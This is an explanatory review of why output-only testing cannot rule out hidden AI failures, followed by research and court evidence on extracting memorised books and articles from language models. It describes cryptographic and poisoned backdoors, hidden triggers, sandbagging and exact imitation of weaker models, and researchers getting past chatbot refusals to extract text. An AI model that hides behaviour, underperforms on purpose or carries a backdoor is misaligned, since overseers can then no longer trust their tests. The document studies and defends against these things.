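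Correctness on every case is much harder to establish. There are 8.1 × 10^19 sums of two ten-digit numbers. One model could get them all right while another fails only on a block of a million neighbouring sums somewhere in the list. A billion tests would have at most about a 1 in 81,000 chance of hitting that block. If they all missed it, both models would have perfect records.

Wu and colleagues prove a limit for programs that take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1, where 1 stands for a failure. No method that makes T queries can reliably count the failures to within M for every such program if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the 2^n possible inputs.

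In the proof, the tester receives either a perfect program or one with a randomly placed block of 2M + 1 failures, each half the time. At least three quarters of the time, no query would land in the block. The tester then has to give the same estimate for both programs, but no number is within M of both failure counts, 0 and 2M + 1. The estimate is therefore wrong at least three eighths of the time.

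The argument works because the faulty program can be very simple. It only has to check whether its input lies between two fixed numbers, so limiting program size does not exclude it. The result can hold even when the tester makes more queries than there are bits in the program's description. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks but have not proved it.

Output tests can be enough if the tester knows more about the model. A parity function indicates whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester somehow knew that a model computed a parity function, twenty random tests would fail to expose a wrong one only about once in a million times.

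### A condition that rarely occurs in testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines a model whose bad behaviour depends on a hidden condition. When the condition does not hold, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. The condition holds for a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in real use. The difference need not involve deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose maker tests it on very few snowy roads and whose owner lives where it snows.

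As in the rule of three, the chance that m random tests all miss the condition is (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 1 in 10,000, then:

- 1,000 tests miss it 90% of the time.
- 10,000 tests miss it 37% of the time.
- About 30,000 tests are needed for a 95% chance of hitting it, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance.

The risk in real use, however, depends on δ. Suppose the condition holds for 10% of real inputs and always leads to harm. The safe model then never causes harm, while the unsafe one causes it 10% of the time, and 1,000 tests will usually give the same results for both. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk, the average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

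(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

L, the extra harm per input when the condition is on, is 1 in this example. With 1,000 tests, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points. The bound stays close to its maximum while mε, the expected number of tests that meet the condition, is small.

Srivastava proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help a tester if the condition holds on inputs scattered as if at random, because m queries still have at most an mε chance of hitting one. But on average, such a condition is also rare in real use, so it hides only a small risk.

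Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a condition that a clever tester cannot find but that is common in use. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the condition holds when f(π) = x. The function f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Someone with the secret can find a matching π for every x. A tester without it could still meet the condition by picking any π and setting x to f(π), so the proof has to make the strong assumption that the tester cannot compute f at all.

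All these results also assume that the model gives no sign of the problem while the condition is off. If it gave slightly unusual answers to related questions, the tester could follow them up. The difficulty also disappears if the tester can sample from real use. With δ at 10%, a sample of 30 real inputs has about a 96% chance of including at least one that meets the condition. This is a good reason to monitor a model after release, although by then it may already have done harm.

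### Exact imitation of a weaker model

Mahran asks what a grader can learn about which inputs a model can tell apart. In one example, the inputs are twenty worked solutions to a problem, one for each combination of a final answer from 0 to 9 and valid or flawed reasoning. The grader reads only the final answer. It sends the model a solution, and the model passes if it returns one with the same final answer.

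A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer can give acceptable replies to all twenty solutions, but so can a model that reads only the answer, so the grader can't tell which one it is testing. A model that misreads 8 as 3 can't pass them all, because it has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and a matching one ending in 8, and the grader will reject at least one of those replies.

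A model that passes every case must be able to make at least the distinctions that the grader makes, because it can't respond to a difference that it doesn't detect. It may also detect differences that don't affect its outputs, so passing sets no upper limit on what it can distinguish. Passing doesn't establish a minimum level of skill either, because a program that copied its input would also pass.

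The result about imitation follows from the same reasoning. If a strong model can distinguish any inputs that a weak one can, it can in principle give exactly the weak model's reply to every input. No grader, however perceptive, could then tell the two models apart from their replies. Harder questions don't help, because the strong model can also answer those as the weak one would.

Mahran also shows that treating failure as a sign of concealment can be worse than useless. In the example, a tester who did this would accuse the model that honestly misreads 8 as 3, but never one that was hiding its ability to read the reasoning. Adding another grader that reads the reasoning would let a cooperative model prove that it can read it too, but a model that kept hiding this ability would still look just like one that lacked it.

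The theorem assumes that replies depend only on the current input, including any random seed. It proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could find it or would try to. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a stronger one would have to predict every mistake the weaker one makes. Real attempts are much clumsier. In experiments by Li and colleagues that Mahran discusses, models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Even when the models had information about the monitor, it approved only 16% to 36% of their successful attempts to underperform.

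### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Hiding a behavior completely from output tests is easier when someone builds it into the model on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

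The backdoor uses a digital signature, a standard way to prove who wrote a message. A secret key produces the signature, and a public key checks it. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The altered model treats most of the application as a message and the unimportant digits as a possible signature. It makes its normal decision unless the signature is valid, in which case it makes whatever decision the company wants.

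Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and that no efficient tester with only black-box access can tell the altered model from the original. To see a difference, the tester would have to submit an input with a valid signature, which would require forging one. Watching other people use the backdoor doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Unlike Srivastava's construction, this one stays secure even if the tester knows exactly how the model checks its inputs.

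The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. The theorem is also about backdoors that someone plants deliberately, so it gives no reason to expect one in an honestly trained model.

A user can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops ways to do this with only black-box access when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, suppose a user wants 23 + 34 but fears that this exact question triggers a backdoor. The user picks two random numbers, say 41 and 17, and asks for 64 + 51 and 41 + 17 instead. Subtracting the second answer, 58, from the first, 115, gives 57, and the model never receives the original question. Nobody knows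 how to do the same for a request to write an essay.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All four results concern the worst-case model in a very broad class. Real networks are trained on data, and that training may rarely produce a perfectly hidden condition or an isolated block of errors. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions.

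*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the objection some mathematical support. Many attackers plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, adding examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. If the attack works, the model has learned from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training process and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way.

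Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger rule that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it does not help a tester find the first one. Kaneko says the theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. Inputs that trigger an easily learned rule can still be extremely rare in tests.

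Trained networks are also not always as well behaved as the objection requires. In the studies of rare failures, small changes to a maths problem or a request sometimes greatly raised the chance of a wrong or harmful answer. However, these weak spots were far less well hidden than behaviour concealed by cryptography, and researchers did find them.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that relies on outputs alone and covers every model in the class. They do not establish how likely any particular model is to be dangerous. A tester can still draw conclusions by assuming, for example, that failures are not confined to a tiny set of inputs, but has to state that assumption and give evidence for it.

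### What internal access adds in theory

Reading a program can reveal a check that no practical number of tests would trigger. The faulty program in Wu and colleagues' proof contains a visible comparison with two fixed numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide their signature check from someone inspecting the model. An inspector could find the check and reject the model, even without being able to produce an input that triggers it.

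In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has a full description of a model and must decide whether one suspicious input is a trigger. The attacker has changed the model's answer on the trigger but left almost all other answers unchanged. Defence is possible only if the trigger is random rather than chosen by the attacker.

Their clearest example is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input. Only about one random input in a million reaches a given answer 20 questions deep. A change that affects very few inputs must involve a deep branch, so the defender counts the questions the suspicious input passes through and raises an alarm if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once. A black-box tester trying random inputs would need about a million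 attempts to reach such a branch once.

For other kinds of model, the defender can train several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and take a vote among them on the suspicious input. The new models are unlikely to learn an exception that affects almost no inputs, so a vote that differs from the suspect model's answer is a warning sign. With unlimited computing time, this works if the share of altered answers is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which models of that kind can give every possible combination of answers. The defence uses only the suspect model's outputs, but somebody must supply the suspicious input.

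Even a full description of a model is not always enough to defend against a backdoor. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is infeasible to understand. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can use obfuscation to defeat every efficient defender if the model can be any program of reasonable size. Goldwasser and colleagues also tampered with only the random numbers used in training to build a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, and they call it a proof of concept because developers normally train such random starting weights further. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later researchers used obfuscation to extend the idea to a class of language models.

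Srivastava offers a more optimistic result about probes, which are small programs that read a model's activations. Suppose a probe detects the hidden condition 90% of the time when it is on and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is off. If the probe flags 13.5% of real inputs, the tester can work out how common the condition really is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 10%

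This formula is correct, but it is weak evidence for the value of internal access. Srivastava gives the tester with the probe a sample of real inputs, which the black-box tester doesn't get. Anyone with that sample could run the model on it and count the harmful outputs directly. Measuring the probe's detection rate also requires known examples of the hidden condition. Srivastava then estimates the total risk, but the correction for the harm per triggered input has an algebraic error. For a probe that catches half the cases and never raises a false alarm, the correction gives twice the true harm.

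Mahran's floor applies to probes too. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. Identical readings prove that a distinction is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations it reads. Otherwise, the model may still distinguish the inputs in a way the probe misses.

### What current methods can do

No current method gives a complete account of what a large language model computes, so nobody can inspect one the way Christiano and colleagues inspect a decision tree. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, provides partial evidence. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, and reports finding internal content that does not appear in the model's output. The company says such techniques make unsafe behaviour easier to detect. They give a tester new leads,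 but the absence of dangerous content in a translation doesn't prove that the model contains none.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's move towards work it can check against concrete safety problems in today's models. One influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, which is hard to establish from answers alone.

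Access to the weights also allows tests that require little understanding of them. Tice and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to models' weights. This worsened the performance of models working at their real ability, but often improved that of models told to underperform, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the skill. In all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, at least one noise level significantly raised the underperforming model's score. This doesn't contradict Mahran's theorem, which covers only tests of an unchanged model. The method isn't guaranteed to detect underperformance, because on a harder task the noise might destroy the skill first.

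Researchers who disagree about how much access auditors need can still agree that outputs matter. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits require more than querying a model and observing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves. An auditor who saw only the weights would still have to run the model to learn what most of its answers look like.

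## Detecting memorised training data from outputs

Outputs alone can sometimes show whether a model's weights hold a particular text. If a model writes out several pages of a novel word for word, and those pages weren't in the prompt, the text must be in its weights in some form. Researchers call this "memorisation", and they use "extraction" to mean getting the model to output the memorised text. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes extraction as an observable consequence of memorisation. Plaintiffs in copyright suits cite extraction tests, and courts must then decide whether a memorised text is legally a copy.

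### Comparing a continuation with the original

The standard test checks whether a model, given the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage, continues with exactly the other 50. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the accepted minimum for a claim of extraction.

Long verbatim matches are strong evidence of memorisation because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If a model gave each correct token in a 50-token passage a 50% chance, it would produce the whole passage about once in 10^15 attempts. Even at 90% per token, it would succeed only 0.5% of the time. A model that reliably produces the exact passage must give nearly every token a probability close to 100%, and for ordinary prose that almost always means it has memorised the passage.

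A model can continue some passages correctly without having memorised them from a particular document. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as the alphabet, a run of December dates and a numbered list of US presidents. Many of the passages that a small model completed in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear in so many documents that a match is little evidence that the model was trained on any particular one. The prompt can also supply the answer. A chatbot given "Repeat after me" and the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* will produce that line whether or not it has memorised it.

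As with leaked test questions, the best control is material that came out after training ended. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the test required only 10 matching tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. When the test required 50, the model completed 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the newer ones, which turned out to be in the training data.

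Controls can also expose a faulty test. Earlier researchers had searched for short prompts that made a model output a chosen sentence, and had treated success as a sign of memorisation. Their method worked on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used it to get the same line out of Llama 2 13B, but they also got a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model could not have memorised because it was trained long before.

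The tester scores each suspect passage by the probability that the model produces it, and scores N control passages the same way. The tester then claims memorisation only for passages that score above a chosen control. If that control has the Kth highest score among the controls, a passage that was not in the training data has at most a K/(N + 1) chance of scoring above it. With 999 controls and the highest score as the threshold, that chance is at most 1 in 1,000.

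The guarantee depends on how closely the controls match the suspect passages. A tester checking for memorised Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, would have to use other mysteries as controls, because there will be no new Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle.

Some researchers cite examples like the list of presidents to argue that extraction is unreliable evidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the training data still contained near-copies of the supposedly unseen texts. Well-matched controls also address the problem, because they will score highly too if such lists are easy to complete.

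### The chance of extraction per attempt

A single attempt at extraction can miss memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that Pythia 12B, an open model, had memorised. The correct token was the most probable one at each of the first 36 positions of the continuation, but only the second most probable at the 37th. A decoder that always takes the most probable token chose the wrong one there and never returned to the passage. Random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

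Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction by a probability. If q is the chance that one attempt produces the passage, the calculation for retries gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts:

1 − (1 − q)^n

To reach a chance of at least p, the tester needs:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q = 0.001, an even chance of extracting the text takes log 0.5 / log 0.999, or about 693 attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 2,995. Hayes and colleagues do not set a universal n and p because the acceptable risk depends on the text. For example, a thief can check whether an extracted credit card number works, so several failed attempts may not matter.

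A tester who can read token probabilities can calculate q by running the known text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this against 1,000 sampled continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched. Without token probabilities, the tester has to sample repeatedly, and 1,000 failures show only that q is probably below 0.3% (by the rule of three). Sampling is even harder with commercial chatbots, because they tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it and give users little control over the decoder.

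A tester who sees only outputs can miss most of what a model has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, after removing quotations that the model could have seen elsewhere. The most probable passages from the later books had probabilities of 10^−27 to 10^−21, depending on the book. If passages more probable than these count as memorised, the model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages with a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have the same chance of appearing, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

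Each of these thresholds depends on a single control book, but 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the researchers made its threshold 100,000 times stricter.

Tests that require an exact match miss even more memorised text because they don't count near-verbatim copies. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation, but at least a 35.8% chance of producing either it or a near-verbatim variant.

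### Books in models with public weights

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

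They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated q for the second half of each window. They counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one passage with q above a chosen threshold. The table shows coverage of two books for three models whose training data included Books3.

| Model | Book | Coverage at q of 1% or more | Coverage at q of 50% or more |
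|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but a low average extraction rate does not rule out extensive memorisation of a particular book. Only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet it had memorised almost all of *1984*.

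Two controls support the 0.1% threshold. The first was Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. The second was four books published in 2025, too late for the Llama models' training. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a q of 10^−15 or higher.

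The tester has to supply 50 tokens of the original for every 50 the model returns, so high coverage does not mean that a user could get the whole book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers had to insert chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. They call the result an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

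### Books in commercial products

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 without access to token probabilities. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. If the first answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, as extraction. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

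| Model | Share of book extracted | Effect of safeguards | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Refused until the researchers got round its safeguards | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Complied with the first request, but a copyright filter interrupted early trials | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Complied | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Refused until the researchers got round its safeguards, then refused again after chapter one | $1.37 |

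These are the best runs observed, and the settings differed between models, so they show what was possible but cannot be used to rank the models. Most runs on other books recovered no more than 10% of the text. GPT-4.1 scored low because of its second refusal, so the figure is not evidence that it had memorised only the first chapter.

The 100-word minimum excluded imitation, so none of GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* counted, even though it had the right characters and plot elements. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models got past the first step.

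### A dispute over short matches

Fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text that the released product withholds. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 books not used in the fine-tuning, and report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

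Cooper, who also co-wrote most of the extraction studies described above, argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts any match of five or more words and pools the matches from 100 answers per excerpt. The summaries also contain names, events and some exact phrases from the book. If a summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised the sentence. Cooper adds that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, a score that Liu and colleagues treat as very little extraction.

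Liu and colleagues score the models' answers about one book against an unrelated book to estimate how many matches arise by chance. The average score was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% when they fine-tuned and tested on the same author and 48.5% when they tested on other authors. This control does not rule out leaks, because the summaries described a different book from the one used for scoring. Running the whole procedure on books published after training, as Cooper suggests, would be a better check.

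The study's breakdown by length supports part of the objection. In the tests on other authors, 76.6% of the words counted came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from matches of 50 or more. But the long matches are hard to explain without memorisation. For GPT-4o, 68.9% of *Coraline* fell within matches of at least 50 words, and the longest match in the study was more than 460 words. The study is therefore good evidence that these models memorised long stretches of some books, but poor evidence of how much they memorised in total.

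It also suggests that training a model to be a chat assistant hides memorised text without removing it. Before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, GPT-4o never matched more than 26 words in a row. Llama 3.1 405B scored up to 92% before chat training and 10.5% to 24.5% after it. When they then fine-tuned the chat version, it scored 49.7% to 80.3%.

### Images

Researchers can test image generators similarly, by measuring the distance between images instead of counting matching words. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues chose 350,000 of the most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a generator with public weights. They generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all, and found close copies of 94 training images.

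The test compared pictures tile by tile, because two unrelated pictures with the same plain background can otherwise count as a match, much as unrelated texts can match because they share common phrases. Duplicated images are especially likely to be memorised, yet the test recovered only about one in 3,700 of them.

### When extraction fails

A model can memorise only what it was trained on, so a valid extraction shows that the text, or a close copy of it, was in the training data. But text in the training data may not be extractable. *Sandman Slim*, for example, is in Books3, but hardly any of it was extractable from any model that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested.

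A failure may also depend on the prompt. Lengthening the prompts from 50 to 800 tokens raised the coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, all four commercial models failed at the first step on both *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that is in Books3, and the control novel, which was published too late to be in their training data. A failure at that step therefore can't show whether a book was in the training data.

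Extracting a text from a model does not identify which copy the developer used, because people quote popular books all over the internet. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. When the search ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were missing. About 90% had no exact match, which had seemed to suggest that the models had trained on complete books.

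### Membership inference

Training text that nobody can extract may still leave a weaker trace, which membership inference uses to guess whether the text was in the training data. Many methods assume that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so they need token probabilities. One of the simplest, Zlib, compares the text's surprisal with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. This makes the method less likely to flag a text just because it is repetitive.

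Many published results are in dispute because the trained-on and new texts in the tests also differed in other ways. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, takes its trained-on texts from before 2017 and its new texts from after 2023, so a method could do well by picking up on dates and recent events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can do far better than published methods on the same benchmarks. The paper instead compares data that a model processed before a fixed point in its training with data that it processed afterwards, since both come from the same source.

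Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 methods on the OLMo 2 models. They matched texts from the training data with unseen texts by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality. To check the match, they trained a classifier on the words of each text alone, without querying the model. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The best membership inference methods averaged only 0.68, although curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other texts. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the texts, some methods' AUROCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

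An AUC of 0.68 is too low to justify accusing a developer of training on a particular text. Suppose a method flags 60% of trained-on texts and 30% of new ones, and 100 of 1,000 suspect texts were in the training data. It will flag 60 of those 100 and 270 of the other 900, so 82% of the texts it flags will not have been in the training data. A stricter threshold would reduce these false positives, but it would also miss more of the texts the developer did use. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC do not measure true memorisation, and calls for a benchmark that uses several measures.

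## Output evidence in the OpenAI copyright litigation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build products such as ChatGPT. Four other groups of news publishers have brought similar claims, and a federal court in New York is handling all of these cases together with a suit by book authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. The parties' experts have run hundreds of millions of prompts and searched tens of millions of real conversations for memorised text.

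OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. OpenAI argues that it copied the texts to teach its models general patterns of language, and that ChatGPT almost never shows users the originals. The second claim depends on how often ChatGPT regurgitates those texts.

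### The Times's exhibit of 100 articles

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contains 100 examples in which GPT-4 received the opening of an article and produced text that closely matched what came next. In an objection to a court order, OpenAI (2025) describes the exhibit as support for an allegation that ChatGPT can recite articles verbatim.

That is a capability claim, and the exhibit is strong evidence for it. The 100 long matches would prove that GPT-4 had memorised parts of those articles even if thousands of other attempts had failed, but they can't show how often ChatGPT reproduces such passages for its users.

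OpenAI mostly disputes how often its models regurgitate text. On its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force regurgitation, and says that people do not use ChatGPT this way. In its 2024 motion to dismiss, it put the number of attempts in the tens of thousands. But in its brief in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) concedes that a model asked to complete a memorised passage may write the next few sentences verbatim, though it calls this "highly atypical".

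In March 2026, OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and to let OpenAI question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The full record would show how many attempts failed, which settings the consultant used, and whether any prompt contained the text that the model supposedly recalled. If a prompt did contain that text, the example would be much weaker evidence of memorisation.

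OpenAI may once have been able to check some of this itself. In a joint motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI searched its API logs for the exhibit's examples shortly after the Times sued. They also say that it destroyed nearly all of those logs.

### The published figures

*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all put their arguments to the judge on 4 September 2026. OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. The authors, filing as Class Plaintiffs (2026), argue that the models reproduce their books for users, but the public version of their motion blacks out nearly all the evidence for this.

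Most of the publicly available figures therefore come from OpenAI, including figures that its opponents' experts produced. The news figures below are from OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and the book figures are from OpenAI's brief in the authors' case.

| Test | Run by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real chats for news articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim instances |
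| Search of real chats for books | OpenAI's expert | 95 million outputs from 20 million conversations | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances |
| Search of real chats for books | Authors | 108 million conversation logs | 31 instances |
| Prompts about 710 random articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs | No instances |
| Adversarial prompts, 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts | An average of 2.3% of the content |
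| Adversarial prompts, news | Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works |
| Adversarial prompts, books | Authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts | Longest passage 1,899 words |

Searching real chats measures propensity, and the prompts about 710 articles test what the models do by default when someone mentions an article. Only the adversarial prompts test capability. OpenAI cites all these results to argue that regurgitation is rare, but a low rate in real chats is weak evidence about what the models have memorised.

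### Real conversations

Finding 24 instances in 20 million conversations gives a rate of 1.2 per million. If the instances are independent, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 36 instances, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The interval would be wider if several came from the same user or article. Random error is still a minor problem, because even 1.8 per million is a very low rate.

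The definition of an instance matters more. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the publishers, who had not yet received the conversations, conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of them might support their case. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, 8 to 50 times the 24 instances that OpenAI's expert later reported. The longest matches in the news brief are 29 and 43 words. Researchers generally require at least about 37 words before they call a match extraction, so some of the 24 may be weak evidence of memorisation. But a shorter match can still be a sentence copied from an article, which is what the publishers object to.

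The rate also depends on the denominator. OpenAI's books brief mentions both 95 million outputs and 20 million conversations before giving a rate of 0.00007%, which is 14 divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by outputs gives 0.000015%, about a fifth of that rate. The rate per conversation is better for estimating how many chats contain copied text, and the rate per output is better for estimating how likely a single answer is to contain it.

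The rates from the publishers' experts can't safely be compared with one another, because they may not share a denominator. OpenAI's news brief gives the rates as 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate would amount to 0.4 of an instance in the sample of 20 million conversations, so its expert must have divided by a larger number, perhaps the number of outputs.

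All these denominators include a very large number of chats in which nobody wanted a news article. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned an article in the suit, the 24 instances would come from 20,000 relevant conversations, a rate of 0.12%, or a thousand times the published figure. A publisher worried about readers who use ChatGPT to avoid paying for articles would want to know that rate, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

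The searches also covered only the works in the suits, so they did not count regurgitation of anyone else's writing. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of news works at 10.8 million, while OpenAI's expert searched for 212 books. The searches found 14 instances of regurgitation from the 212 books and only 24 from the millions of articles, which suggests that ChatGPT is much more likely to repeat a line from a bestseller than one from a typical article.

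The authors' larger search partly tests whether OpenAI's filters explain the low rates. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation. These logs and the 20 million conversations total 108 million, so the authors probably searched both sets. If they found about 14 instances in the 20 million, as OpenAI's expert did, they found only about 17 in the 88 million older logs. The rate was then lower without the filter than with it, which is some evidence that regurgitation was already rare in ordinary chats. But OpenAI had earlier told the court that this older data was "non-representative" and "incomplete".

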